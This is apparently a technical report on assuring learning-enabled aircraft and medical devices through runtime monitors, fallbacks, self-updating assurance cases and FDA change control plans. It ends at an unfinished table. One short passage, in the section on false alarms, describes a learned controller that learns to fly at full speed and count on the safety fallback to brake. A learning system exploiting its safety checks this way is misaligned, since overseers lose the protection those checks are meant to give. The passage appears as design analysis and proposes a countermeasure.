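In Rushby's theorems, a learned rule requires a new proof because it changes the system S. With runtime assurance, S can instead consist of the monitor, the switch, the fallback and a component that may issue any command. A new rule does not change this S, so the proof, the evidence and the approved design can all stay the same.

Suppose the maker had built the survey drone this way, with a monitor that blocks turns for four minutes after a link loss and R1 as the fallback. When the drone learns the original R2 and tries to turn as soon as the link drops, the monitor blocks the turn and R1 keeps the drone on course. After four minutes, the monitor lets R2 send the drone to the alternate site. The drone behaves almost as if an engineer had corrected R2, although nobody has seen the rule.

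The same reasoning would help with software that learns only on the ground. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) searched for failures of an experimental Boeing taxiing system in a flight simulator, then retrained its network and eliminated several of the failures. Normally, a retrained network is a design change that needs new evidence. With an approved monitor and fallback around it, the maker might be able to install the retrained network without revising the safety argument.

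According to Cofer, the goal for F3269 was to persuade the FAA that such monitors are sufficient, so that a drone's complex function could change after certification without recertifying the vehicle. ASTM is more cautious in the 2021 edition, listing upgrades after certification among the benefits but promising only to "minimize" later changes to the approval. It also notes that no accepted formal guidance existed at the time for certifying commercial drones with complex functions. None of the studies described here reports an authority letting a maker change a learned component without a new approval.

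The approach has become more popular since then. In *GURU*, a system by the company MSBAI, learned models propose actions, a rules engine checks them against hard limits, and validated physics models make the final decision. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) have used it for engineering simulations, tracking objects in orbit, and simulated teams of 200 aircraft. They write that aviation, nuclear and national-security guidance now requires this pattern. For civil aviation, however, they cite only concept papers, a roadmap and an unfinished standard, which show where opinion is heading but do not give developers a procedure to follow.

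### False alarms and lost benefits

A cautious monitor will sometimes interrupt a component that is working correctly. The drone's monitor makes 36,000 checks an hour, so even one false alarm per million checks would stop the drone unnecessarily about every 28 hours. Control could also switch repeatedly between the learned component and the fallback controller near the monitor's threshold. ASTM recommends setting an acceptable rate of false alarms and preventing this rapid switching.

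One remedy is to make it harder to return to the learned component than to leave it. The drone might switch to its fallback at 26 metres but return only once it is 40 metres from the edge. Another is to try a milder response first, like the slow setting in the taxiing study. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, describes an aircraft with two neural networks. If dirt on the camera lens affects one network badly, the monitor can switch to the other, and it uses a conventional fallback only if neither is good enough. Under one rule, image quality must be poor for 10 seconds before the system changes networks. That delay is reasonable when the aim is better performance, but a drone flying towards the edge at 10 m/s would cover 100 metres in that time.

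A monitor can also prevent a learned component from helping in the situations it was built for. The F-15's network was meant to help when damage made the ordinary controller perform poorly. If that controller is also the fallback, the monitor must either switch off the network when the pilot needs it most or let the aircraft enter conditions where no fallback works. Runtime assurance is better suited to learning that makes an undamaged aircraft more efficient. R2 is a favourable case because a four-minute delay uses some battery, but the drone still has a closer place to land.

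Better information can reduce the loss. Fulton and Platzer's drone gains 15 metres of usable airspace when it rules out the two weaker braking models. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* treats the monitor's decisions as an optimisation problem.

If the monitor always stops the drone in time, the learning component is never exposed to the consequences of flying too close to the edge, so it may learn to fly at full speed and rely on the fallback controller to brake. The developer could discourage this by counting each intervention as a failure during learning.

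### Hazards that no monitor measures

Runtime assurance protects only against hazards that someone has identified and that the aircraft can measure. For example, the corrected R2 may send the drone to an alternate site where someone has parked a truck, and neither the four-minute monitor nor the airspace monitor would raise an alarm.

AVSI's *Final Report AFE 87* (2020) discusses how to monitor a network that classifies images. A monitor cannot check a requirement such as "correct 93 per cent of the time" on a single image. It could instead check that the aircraft stays a safe distance from every object, however the network classifies it. This works if another sensor can detect the objects. But developers often want machine learning because conventional methods cannot do the job, and then the monitor may have no independent source of information. For example, if only a neural network can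 recognise a truck, a simple monitor cannot tell when the network has missed it.

Looking for hazards more systematically partly addresses this problem. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses a neural network that flies an unmanned aircraft into formation with a piloted one. Monitors guard against collisions and keep the aircraft within a set area. The test aircraft also has a safety pilot on board and automatic limits on its flight conditions. Several of the ASTM examples have a similar last resort, but a pilot cannot take over a drone that has lost its link.

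Monitors can also depend on the same faulty sensor as the component they guard. AVSI therefore calls for redundancy and independence, which add to the cost of the protective parts. R2 could keep using the drone's Level D battery gauge, since unassured software may use unassured data. But a monitor that keeps the drone from running out of power would need a trustworthy reading, so the maker might have to upgrade the gauge.

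Several monitors may raise alarms at once and call for incompatible responses. If the battery falls too low during the four-minute wait, one monitor would trigger an immediate return home, while another would block the turn. ASTM requires an arbitrator to choose between them, but someone has to decide in advance whether a possible conflict with other aircraft is worse than a possible crash from an empty battery.

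### A fallback that starts in a bad position

A verified fallback is guaranteed to be safe only if it takes over in a state that its verification covered. Braking at 2 m/s² keeps the drone inside its airspace if it starts 26 metres from the edge, but not if it starts at 20. The fallback may also be less effective by the time the drone needs it. If a weak motor halves the braking to 1 m/s², the drone will need 51 metres to stop, but the monitor will still switch to the fallback only 26 metres from the edge.

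The developer could set every threshold for the worst foreseeable fault, but the resulting margins would waste much of the airspace. Alternatively, the monitor could keep checking whether the fallback would still work. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) goes further by using runtime checks instead of requiring the fallback to be verified beforehand. This would allow more capable fallbacks, including ones too complicated to prove correct, but the onboard checks become more complicated and have to finish in time.

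A fallback controller may have to do more than reach a safe state. A drone hovering 1 metre from the edge is safe for now, but its battery is draining. The fallback needs a complete plan, such as hovering until four minutes have passed and then flying home, with enough power for both. ASTM allows a monitor to switch from one recovery function to another, and each function has to work from wherever the previous one leaves the aircraft.

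Cofer asks whether developers can always build a monitor and fallback that are easier to verify than the learned component. They can when the aircraft has to respect an airspace boundary, but doing so looks much harder when it has to choose a landing site in an unfamiliar town.

### Who checks the checker

If the safety argument rests on the monitor, a mistake in the monitor could undermine that argument for every learned rule at once. The monitor flies on the aircraft, so DO-178C applies to it. The tools engineers use on the ground to create or analyse it need qualification under DO-330, unless someone checks their output by other means.

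The amount of evidence needed to qualify a software tool depends on what could go wrong if the tool fails. A code generator could put an error into the aircraft's software, while an analysis tool could only fail to find one. There are five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. For the drone's Level B software, a tool that generates the monitor's code would need TQL-2. A tool that checks the code would need only TQL-5, or TQL-4 if engineers also used its results to justify skipping other work.

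This difference makes it attractive to check a generator's output each time instead of qualifying the generator. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents CopilotVerifier, a tool that does this for Copilot, a language that NASA uses to write monitors for experimental drones and rovers. An engineer describes the monitor in Copilot, a compiler translates the description into C, and CopilotVerifier tries to prove that the two versions behave identically.

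CopilotVerifier checks that the C code matches the Copilot version one time step at a time. In one example, a thermostat averages the last five temperature readings, turning the heating on below 18 degrees and off above 21. In the Copilot version, the readings form an endless stream. The C version stores only five readings and overwrites the oldest each time. CopilotVerifier shows that if the stored readings match the stream before a step, they will still match afterwards, and that both versions trigger the same actions. Since they also match at the start, they match for as long as the monitor runs. The tool can also prove that memory errors will not crash the C code.

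The team finished the project in just under a year, and the tool needs no human guidance for most monitors. The tool found several errors in Copilot, including incorrect C code and unsafe use of memory. In one case, the C code for a function that gives the sign of a number returned 1 for zero, instead of the 0 that Copilot's definition gave. A drone monitor might use this function to tell whether the drone is moving towards the edge, moving away or hovering. With the faulty code, the monitor would treat a hovering drone as one moving towards the edge.

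The proof covers only the step from the description to the C code, so the translation of that code into instructions for the aircraft's processor needs separate evidence. Scott and colleagues also distinguish verifying a monitor from validating it, which means showing that it enforces what people intended. Suppose an engineer writes 40 seconds instead of four minutes in the drone's monitor. CopilotVerifier would still prove that the C code blocks turns for 40 seconds, and the drone could turn more than three minutes before air traffic controllers expect it to.

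## Systems that redo their own assurance after reconfiguring

A monitor and a fallback let the safety argument stay the same while a learned component changes. Other systems are designed to repeat part of the assurance work on board after every change. The University of Stuttgart has designed one for avionics computers, and a team from the universities of York, Leuven and Linnaeus has built one for software that adapts to failing sensors. Neither system learns rules, but both automate steps that engineers would otherwise repeat by hand, so they give some idea of how much of that work a program could do for R2.

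### An avionics platform that plans its own configuration

On a modern aircraft, engineers decide before flight which shared computer runs each function and when. Annighoefer, Reinhart and colleagues (2021), in *The Concept of an Autonomic Avionics Platform*, estimate that an aircraft has about 4,000 functions and connected devices on 50 such computers. Their platform, Plug&Fly Avionics, would work out the arrangement itself. It would redo it after a hardware failure (about once in 10,000 hours) and after maintenance (about once in 100 hours). It would also redo it at each new phase of flight, about every ten minutes, which is too often for a human authority to approve each new configuration.

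The platform plans from a detailed model of itself, which contains:

- the computers, the connected devices and the links between them
- the tasks each computer can run, the resources they need and their longest running times
- the ways each device can fail, and how often
- the logic of each function, with its timing, safety and security requirements
- the present assignment of tasks and signals to computers

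Each function consists of "basic tasks", such as reading a sensor or calculating one step of a controller. To make a new configuration, a planning program first makes as many copies of these tasks as the safety requirements call for and adds tasks that detect faults by comparing the copies. It then assigns every copy to a computer with enough capacity and plans a schedule and a route for each signal. If the processor running the survey drone's link-loss software failed, the platform would find another one for it and confirm that R1 would still run on time.

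Planning a new configuration is a difficult optimisation problem, and Annighoefer and colleagues doubt that anyone will soon be able to qualify the planning program to a high assurance level. They therefore treat its plans as untrusted, and a separate program, the "virtual qualification authority", must approve each plan before it takes effect. This resembles Simplex, except that the simpler, more trustworthy program checks whole configurations rather than individual commands.

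### What the virtual authority checks

A copy of the virtual authority runs on every computer in the platform. The copies first confirm which devices are really present, for example by checking digital signatures, and agree that they all have the same plan.

They then repeat the safety assessment by building a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could cause a given hazard. Suppose the loss of some function would be catastrophic, and the plan puts it on two computers that each fail once in 100,000 hours. The probability that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, which is below the limit of 10⁻⁹ for large civil aircraft. If both computers share a power supply that fails once in ten million hours, the probability of losing both rises to about 10⁻⁷. The plan then fails the check, and it also breaks a separate rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe.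 But if the model leaves out the shared supply, the calculation still gives 10⁻¹⁰ and the plan passes.

A similar diagram, an attack tree, would cover deliberate interference. This part is less mature because existing tools still need a lot of manual input to produce attack trees.

To check the functions themselves, the platform tests the new configuration in a separate partition. The test uses live or recorded signals, but its outputs don't control anything. The virtual authority compares the results with each function's specification, including its permitted delays. If everything passes, the copies confirm that they agree, and the test partition and the live one swap roles within a single cycle.

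If the plan fails, the old configuration stays in place. The aircraft can keep flying because it still has conventional backup copies of its important functions, which gives the platform time to look for another plan, perhaps one that drops some low-priority functions. This design is sensible because adaptation is used only to keep more functions available for longer, and the required level of safety never depends on a successful reconfiguration.

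A lot of certification work must happen beforehand. Developers must bring the basic tasks up to Level A, show that they have no side effects, and prove offline that they combine into the intended function. The operating system must keep the partitions separate, and the virtual authority also needs Level A assurance. Human engineering representatives would still approve everything that does not depend on the configuration. The onboard checks therefore cover how the platform arranges approved parts, on the assumption that the parts work correctly.

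### What has flown

Annighöfer (2018), in *Can Open Architecture Model Enable Plug&Fly Avionics*, expected such a platform to take more than a decade to fly. A limited version flew much sooner, on a six-rotor drone. Tamaoki, Khamvilai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Avionics System for Multi-agent Computing Resource Sharing under Failures*, used two mission computers, one on board and one on the ground, to generate the drone's waypoints. When they disabled the onboard computer in flight, the ground computer detected the loss, requested a new configuration and took over, and the drone continued safely.

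However, the team, not the platform, had prepared and tested both configurations in advance, because the virtual authority was not yet operational. The planning program was still experimental, and the flight controller that kept the drone stable was not part of the reconfiguration. The flight is good evidence that the platform can switch configurations smoothly, but it did not test the automated assurance.

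The Stuttgart group has since moved towards less critical equipment. *Automatic Configuration and In-Mission Re-Configuration in Avionics Systems*, by Homolya, Kühn and colleagues, extends the idea to passenger cabins, but not to safety-critical flight controls. A cabin system might have to reroute data around a broken network switch or recognise a new light fitting. *Avionics Reconfiguration*, a 2026 seminar abstract from the University of Stuttgart, describes the automatic generation of reconfiguration steps as "still primitive" and lacking formally verified logic.

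The virtual authority may be harder to build than the planning program it checks. The authority needs the platform's model at runtime, and no software for handling such models met Level A in 2021. The Stuttgart model has about 190 classes of object, so Annighoefer and colleagues would rather qualify a small interpreter with fewer than ten and let it read the rest as data. Some certification objectives also require independent evidence, so the platform might need two virtual authorities built in different ways.

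### An assurance case with blanks in it

ENTRUST, described in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017), has gone further, though not on an aircraft. Engineers can support some claims about adaptive software before it enters service, but others only once they know its operating conditions. They therefore write the assurance case (a safety case that may also cover requirements such as performance) in the Goal Structuring Notation with blanks for the missing evidence, which the running system fills in after each change.

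The top goal is that the system always meets its requirements. Two claims support it: the current configuration meets them, and if conditions change, the controller will find and install another that does. Before deployment, engineers use Uppaal to check the controller for general faults, such as getting stuck or making a plan and never carrying it out. Each check took less than 12 minutes.

The controller fills in the blanks, which concern the current configuration, using probabilistic model checking. This method calculates how likely an event is, or the average amount of something to expect, as well as whether a property can fail. The controller stores every version of the completed case so that an auditor can later see why the system chose each configuration. Rushby's runtime certification would monitor the assumptions of a safety case, whereas ENTRUST also replaces evidence and rewrites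 the parts of the case that describe the configuration.

### An underwater vehicle that loses a sensor

Calinescu and colleagues' main example is a simulated underwater vehicle with three sensors that all measure the same property of the water, such as its salinity. The controller can switch each sensor on or off and change the vehicle's speed. The system must meet four requirements.

| Requirement | Condition | When the evidence is produced |
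|---|---|---|
| Measurements | At least 20 accurate measurements per 10 metres | After each change |
| Energy | The sensors use no more than 120 joules per 10 metres | After each change |
| Cost | Of the configurations that meet both conditions, use the one with the lowest cost | After each change |
| Failsafe | Stop the vehicle if the controller has found no suitable configuration within 2 seconds | Before deployment |

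In the published run, the cost is the sum of the energy in joules and 200 divided by the speed in metres per second. The vehicle is travelling at 2.8 m/s with sensors 2 and 3 on, each taking four measurements a second, when sensor 3 slows to one a second. The table below shows the effect, calculated from the published rates.

| | Before the fault | After the fault, same settings | After the fault, new settings |
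|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors on | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 1 and 2 |
| Speed | 2.8 m/s | 2.8 m/s | 3.2 m/s |
| Time to travel 10 metres | 3.57 s | 3.57 s | 3.13 s |
| Measurements in that time | 28.6 | 17.9 | 28.1 |
| Energy for those measurements | 64 J | 42 J | 77 J |

With the old settings, the vehicle would fall short even if every measurement were accurate. Many are inaccurate, and Calinescu and colleagues calculate that only 13 measurements would be good enough.

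The controller evaluates 147 configurations, which combine 21 speeds between 1 and 5 m/s with the seven ways to have at least one sensor on. For each configuration, it models every sensor as a Markov chain, a set of states with known rates or probabilities of moving between them. An active sensor waits, takes a measurement, and gets either an accurate or an inaccurate result. The controller uses these chains to calculate the expected number of accurate measurements and the expected energy use over 10 metres. It discards the configurations that break either limit and picks the one that minimises its cost function from the rest.

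Here the controller chooses sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 m/s. For a given set of sensors, a higher speed lowers both parts of the cost but leaves less time for measurements, so the controller picks the highest speed on its list at which these two sensors still meet the first requirement. It then turns sensor 1 on and sensor 3 off, changes the speed, and enters the new results in the assurance case.

Analysing all 147 configurations took less than 1.5 seconds on a 2.5 GHz laptop, or under 10 milliseconds each, which is within the 2-second limit. But a fourth sensor would raise the number to 315, which would take just over 3 seconds at 10 milliseconds each, and the vehicle would have to stop and wait for an answer. Larger models also take longer to check, and Calinescu and colleagues consider this version suitable for up to hundreds of configurations. In related work, saving earlier results and analysing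 likely changes in advance often cut the average time by a factor of more than ten.

### What the completed case proves

A completed assurance case can guarantee less than its wording suggests. The first requirement is for 20 accurate measurements in every 10 metres, but the published formula requires only that the expected number be at least 20. If measurements arrive at random, as they do in the model, a vehicle that averages exactly 20 will get fewer than 20 on about 47 per cent of its 10-metre stretches.

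The failsafe formula is also weaker than it looks because it sets no deadline. It requires only that the controller eventually plan to stop if the analysis takes more than 2 seconds. As Rushby pointed out about fuel pumps, "eventually" is not enough for a safety property. The controller may well stop the vehicle promptly, but the formula does not establish that it will.

A stricter formula could fix either problem, but the vehicle could not detect the need for one. Calinescu and colleagues assume that the requirements are correct, that they have been translated correctly into formulas, and that the vehicle obeys its controller. They rely on tests and past experience for the software that runs the controller and the model checkers. These are reasonable limits for a research project, but much of the argument in certification would be about them.

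Within those limits, the simulated results are good. In further trials with three to six sensors and randomly chosen energy figures, the controller found a suitable configuration whenever one existed and stopped the vehicle when none did. The method is not specific to vehicles, as Calinescu and colleagues also used ENTRUST for a currency trading system that chooses among 64 combinations of online services.

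### A running measure of confidence

*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) estimates whether a system containing a learned component is working at the moment, whereas ENTRUST calculates whether a configuration should work. The paper applies its method to a drone that taxis along a runway. A neural network with more than two million parameters estimates the aircraft's position from camera images, and a conventional controller steers. The "assurance measure" is the probability that the aircraft stays within 2 metres of the centreline.

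The true position is unknown, so the method divides the runway's width into nine ranges and keeps a probability for each. It updates these probabilities using their previous values, the network's earlier estimates of position and heading, and the latest image. Another program flags images that differ too much from the training data. The measure is the total probability of the seven ranges within 2 metres of the centreline. The same model can also forecast the measure.

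This simplified example, with invented numbers, shows the flag's effect. Suppose the measure is 95 per cent, or odds of 19 to 1 that the aircraft is within the limit. The next image is of a kind that is 30 times as common outside the limit as inside it, so the odds fall to 19 to 30 and the measure to 39 per cent. If the image is flagged as unusual, it is weaker evidence of the aircraft's position. It might then be treated as only 1.5 times as likely outside the limit as inside it, and the measure would fall only to 93 per cent.

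A monitor could use a number like this to determine when to slow the aircraft, but the number can be misleadingly high. Asaadi and colleagues designed their model to spread its probabilities evenly when the data differ from those used to build it. If all nine ranges are equally likely, the measure is 7/9, or 78 per cent, even though the model gives no information about where the aircraft is. On a runway 30 metres wide, the seven ranges within the limit cover only 4 metres, so a position chosen at random would be within the limit just 13 per cent of the time. A developer should set the threshold for action well above 78 per cent, or divide the runway differently.

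The measure also cannot carry over unchanged to a system that has learned something new. Asaadi and colleagues set its probabilities from simulated taxiing with networks that had finished learning. If the network or the controller later behaved differently, those statistics would describe the old system. They recognise that online learning could invalidate an already accepted assurance case. They propose updating the numbers during a mission, for use by machines, but think it makes more sense to update the written argument between missions, because its purpose is to convince people. They left updating the case itself to later work.

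### Tracking an assurance state

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose giving a system an "assurance state" that people can inspect, maintain and re-establish throughout its life. Each safety claim would be linked to its evidence and to the assumptions under which that evidence is valid. New data from operation could strengthen, weaken or overturn a claim.

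For the drone with R2, the assurance state would record that the proof about turning needs to be rerun, that the evidence for the battery still holds, and that nothing yet supports the claim that the alternate site is clear. An engineer could see from this what to work on. A single score would hide these details, and Zheng and colleagues warn against reducing proofs, test results and field data to one. They hope that, as in incremental certification, developers who replace a component will have to re-establish only the evidence affected by the change.

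This is a research agenda, and no system has been built from it. Zheng and colleagues still list the rules for updating such evidence as an open problem. The bookkeeping looks manageable because it resembles the tracing that Kelly and McDermid described for safety cases. The harder problem is deciding automatically how much a surprising observation should weaken a claim.

### From configurations to learned rules

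ENTRUST's blanks would solve part of the problem R2 caused in the drone's safety case. The controller already rewrites the context describing the current configuration, so a similar program could keep C1, the list of link-loss rules, up to date. The case could also include a repeatable goal, "this rule keeps the drone clear of other traffic", with a blank for the checker's report on each new rule. When the drone learned R2, the program would create G3 and try to fill in its blank.

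This would work well if the drone could learn only a battery threshold and a choice between three surveyed sites. With thresholds from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 5, there are 21 × 3 = 63 possible rules, fewer than the underwater vehicle's 147 configurations. If each took 10 milliseconds to check, the drone could check them all in 0.63 seconds. Learning a rule would then amount to choosing a configuration. The developer could also check all 63 rules before the first flight, but a check on board could use current wind and battery figures, as ENTRUST uses the latest sensor rates.

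A rule from outside such a list is harder to deal with because it may depend on something the model leaves out. The original analysis of R1 did not need a battery gauge or an alternate site. If the model contains neither, the program cannot calculate what R2 would do, and the safety case has no place for evidence that the site is clear. Timperley's system could draft a fragment for a rule that nobody had listed, but most of the evidence in it was still missing. The large number of possible rules does not add to the difficulty, because the checker would need to examine only the rule the learning component had already picked and its interactions with the others.

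The Stuttgart platform needs a fixed specification of each function to check new configurations against, but it does not need a list of configurations. Annighoefer and colleagues considered approving every valid configuration beforehand and rejected the idea because it would restrict the platform too much. Moving R1 to another processor leaves its specification unchanged, but R2 changes what the drone is supposed to do. If the specification is "return to base", even the corrected R2 fails the trial run. If it is only "make no turn for four minutes, then land on a clear site", the platform could reject the original R2 and accept the timing of the corrected one, but someone would have had to write this more general specification before the drone learned anything.

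The trial run is also a weak test of learned rules. R2 does nothing until the link fails, so a trial on live signals could last weeks without exercising it. Recorded link failures would help, but in those recordings the drone was following R1. Once R2 commanded its first turn, the recorded positions and battery readings would no longer match the flight R2 would have produced. To continue the test, the platform would need to simulate the flight, and engineers would have to justify that simulation too.

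### No approval so far

No aviation authority is known to have accepted a safety argument updated by the system itself. Annighoefer and colleagues state that their virtual authority is incompatible with current certification procedures, although they believe it could reach an equivalent level of safety. Human authorities expect documents they can review, so the platform would have to produce evidence on demand that people can follow. According to the University of Stuttgart's *Plug&Fly Avionics* project page, an approval authority was to follow the work from 2020 to 2024 and evaluate the result at the end, but the page does not include the outcome. Calinescu and colleagues write that ENTRUST still lacks the industrial evidence needed before approaching a regulator.

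Regulators have sometimes allowed adaptation without such an argument. Calinescu and colleagues cite British rules that let drones of up to 20 kg adapt functions such as power management and collision avoidance, provided they stay within sight of their operators. Much of the safety there comes from the drone's low weight and the person watching it. A survey drone would use R2 after losing its link out of its pilot's sight, when it has no such protection.

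## Medical devices whose future changes are approved in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve future changes when it approves the device. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes and how the maker will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can later make those changes without asking again.

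Congress wrote advance approval of device changes into law in December 2022, in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*. A change that would otherwise need a new submission is exempt if it is consistent with an approved plan. The device must be safe and effective without any of the changes, so a maker cannot use a plan to fix an inadequate device later. The FDA may set performance requirements for the changes and require the maker to report a device that does not work as intended under the plan.

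### The three parts of a plan

The FDA's nonbinding guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI shows what reviewers expect. The August 2025 edition keeps the same three parts as the first final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (December 2024).

The description of modifications lists each planned change in enough detail to test it. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of changes. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The plan lets the maker retrain the software to reduce false alarms, as long as its ability to detect real emergencies stays within a set margin of the original device's.

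The modification protocol describes how the maker will collect new data, retrain the model, test each change, and deliver the update to users. It also includes the pass marks for the tests. The maker has to keep the test data separate from the training data.

The impact assessment describes the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. It resembles the change impact analysis that aircraft engineers do, but the maker writes it before the changes exist.

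Any change not on the list falls outside the plan. In the FDA's example, retrained alarm software turns out to predict instability before it begins. The plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the maker needs a new submission before it can offer the feature. A listed change also falls outside the plan if the maker departs from the protocol. In another example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one it had promised to use, so it also needs a new submission. According to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), the 2025 edition keeps this rule. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can have the device seized.

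### Automatic and local updates

The guidance covers both updates that people make and updates that software makes to itself, including through continuous learning. A plan for automatic updates should state how often they will happen, and the FDA suggests limiting what they can change. However, the FDA promises only to consider such plans, taking into account the device's risks and its own experience with earlier plans. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that an approved plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning. Devices on the market are generally locked after authorisation, according to *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on governing medical AI. The law therefore leaves room for online learning, but most experience so far is with models that people retrain, test and freeze again.

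Updates can also differ between devices. The ventilator company might tune its software for the patients of one hospital and leave the other hospitals' versions unchanged. Its plan would have to state which local conditions justify a change, and the labelling at each hospital would have to describe the version in use there. A fleet of 20 drones with 20 different sets of rules raises the same problem. The FDA approves the procedure that produces the versions, so it does not have to approve each one.

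### A lung-scan program and its second version

Fibresolve, made by the company Imvaria, analyses CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. It reports either that a scan suggests the disease or that the result is inconclusive. The device went on the market without a plan, and in November 2025 the FDA (2025) cleared a version with one. The plan permits three kinds of change:

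- a new model architecture
- new training data
- extra inputs alongside the scan, such as age, sex and lung function

After any of these changes, Imvaria must repeat the kind of statistical tests it used for the original device and show that the new version performs no worse.

The FDA's public summary does not give the pass marks, but *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) does. Some of the researchers work for Imvaria. The FDA's letter shows that the plan came after the original authorisation, although the paper gives them the same date. Version 2 adds a second neural network that uses age, sex and lung function. If the lung function result is missing, the device uses version 1. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

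| Measure | Pass mark | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: patients with the disease whom the device flags | Significantly above 30% | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) |
| Specificity: patients without it whom the device does not flag | Significantly above 80% | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) |
| Change in sensitivity | Loss of less than 10 points, allowing for chance | | +3.6 points (95% interval −1.2 to +9.1) |
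| Change in specificity | Loss of less than 10 points, allowing for chance | | +1.4 points (95% interval −0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 correctly flagged three more patients and wrongly flagged three fewer. The difference is too small to show that version 2 is better, but it only had to be no worse. Imvaria could therefore change a learned component of an authorised device without a new approval, which none of the aviation projects has reported doing.

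Suppose a third version flagged only 30 of the 83 patients, or 36 per cent. This is above 30 per cent, but a device with a true sensitivity of 30 per cent would do at least as well by chance about 14 per cent of the time, so the result would fail at the usual 5 per cent level. Under the FDA's guidance, Imvaria would have to record the failure and leave the existing version in place. It could repeat the test if it traced the failure to something unrelated to the plan, such as a corrupted file. Otherwise, it would have to improve the model or send the FDA a new submission for the change.

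### How good the acceptance test is

A plan can preserve the weaknesses of the original approval. In *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, its review of the first version, the FDA disagreed with how Imvaria had measured success. The company compared the device's sensitivity with that of an expert panel, which diagnosed the disease very cautiously and caught only 13 per cent of cases. But it compared specificity with a fixed 80 per cent, although the panel had achieved 96 per cent. The FDA considered this statistically unsound because both comparisons favoured the device. The agency still authorised the device, citing a "small probable benefit", and required a further study once it was in use. Imvaria now judges updates to the device by much the same standards.

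The test set also doesn't fully match the device's approved use. Only 137 of the 300 scans had slices thin enough to meet Fibresolve's label. On those scans, version 2 had a specificity of 84.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 76.0 to 90.4, so its true specificity could be below 80 per cent. The scans date from 2005 to 2018, and the FDA warned that the original results might not apply to modern equipment.

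Testing every version on the same patients can also bias the results. Imvaria kept those patients out of the training data, so the model can't memorise them, but developers who see the results of each test can still favour versions that happen to suit those patients. If a developer tried ten inadequate versions, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one passed. Nothing suggests that Imvaria did this, and the FDA asks makers how they will prevent this kind of bias. A drone maker that tested every new rule on the same recorded link failures would also need to explain how it prevents it.

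### How widely makers use the plans

Most makers of AI devices have not used this route. *AEGIS* reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Approved AI Medical Devices List*, citing the consultancy Innolitics, reports that 10.2 per cent of new AI clearances included a plan by 2025. This is a vendor's second-hand figure, but it is consistent with a study described in RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The study's researchers saw the low uptake as a missed opportunity.

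The same study found that, for 72 per cent of plans, public documents mentioned all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. Most makers with a notification plan intended to use the labelling or instructions, and only 30 per cent intended to contact users directly.

The FDA seems committed to the idea. In June 2026 it added to its regulations a type of device defined partly by having a plan for future changes (Federal Register, *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging*, 2026). The first example was Caption Health's software for estimating how much of the blood in the heart leaves with each beat. The FDA acknowledges in the order that a change made under an agreed plan could still cause inaccurate results. It requires makers to assess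 the risks of planned changes and to include a version history in the labelling.

### Criticisms and replies

The argument for plans is that ordinary validation assumes a device will stay as it was when approved. *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a 2025 paper, considers this approach unsuitable for models that change with new data. One criticism is that plans are too limited, because makers can list only the improvements they foresee. The FDA replies that it would struggle to judge most changes of use before they happen. A maker can ask to amend its plan, and the agency says it will focus its review on whatever has changed most. But an amendment generally needs a new submission, so plans work best for routine improvements.

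A more serious concern is that the maker both runs the tests and judges the results. The FDA relies on the company's quality system, which must document every change. For the highest-risk devices, the FDA must refuse a plan if the company's manufacturing methods and controls break the quality rules. EASA similarly lets audited design organisations approve some of their own changes. A quality system gives some protection against carelessness, but it does not make up for a weak agreed test.

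Problems may also develop slowly after an update. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual decline in accuracy, because that is not a reportable event. The FDA expects makers to monitor their devices, and a plan can specify how. But its guidance also allows a maker to explain why it does not need a special plan for monitoring performance in use.

The European Union's AI Act similarly exempts changes that a provider defines in advance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law does not specify how detailed the definition must be. A vague definition could let through changes that nobody had properly considered, while a very detailed one might exclude most useful updates.

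### A change plan for the survey drone

Several ideas in aviation come close to a change plan. European guidance already allows some changes to a parameter within a range engineers have verified. Rushby and Timperley both suggested approving in advance everything a learning method could produce, and supporters of ASTM's F3269 standard hoped makers could replace a monitored component without recertifying the aircraft. A change plan would add a fixed procedure for testing and installing each change, and a rule for what happens if a change fails.

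For the survey drone, the plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Possible content |
|---|---|
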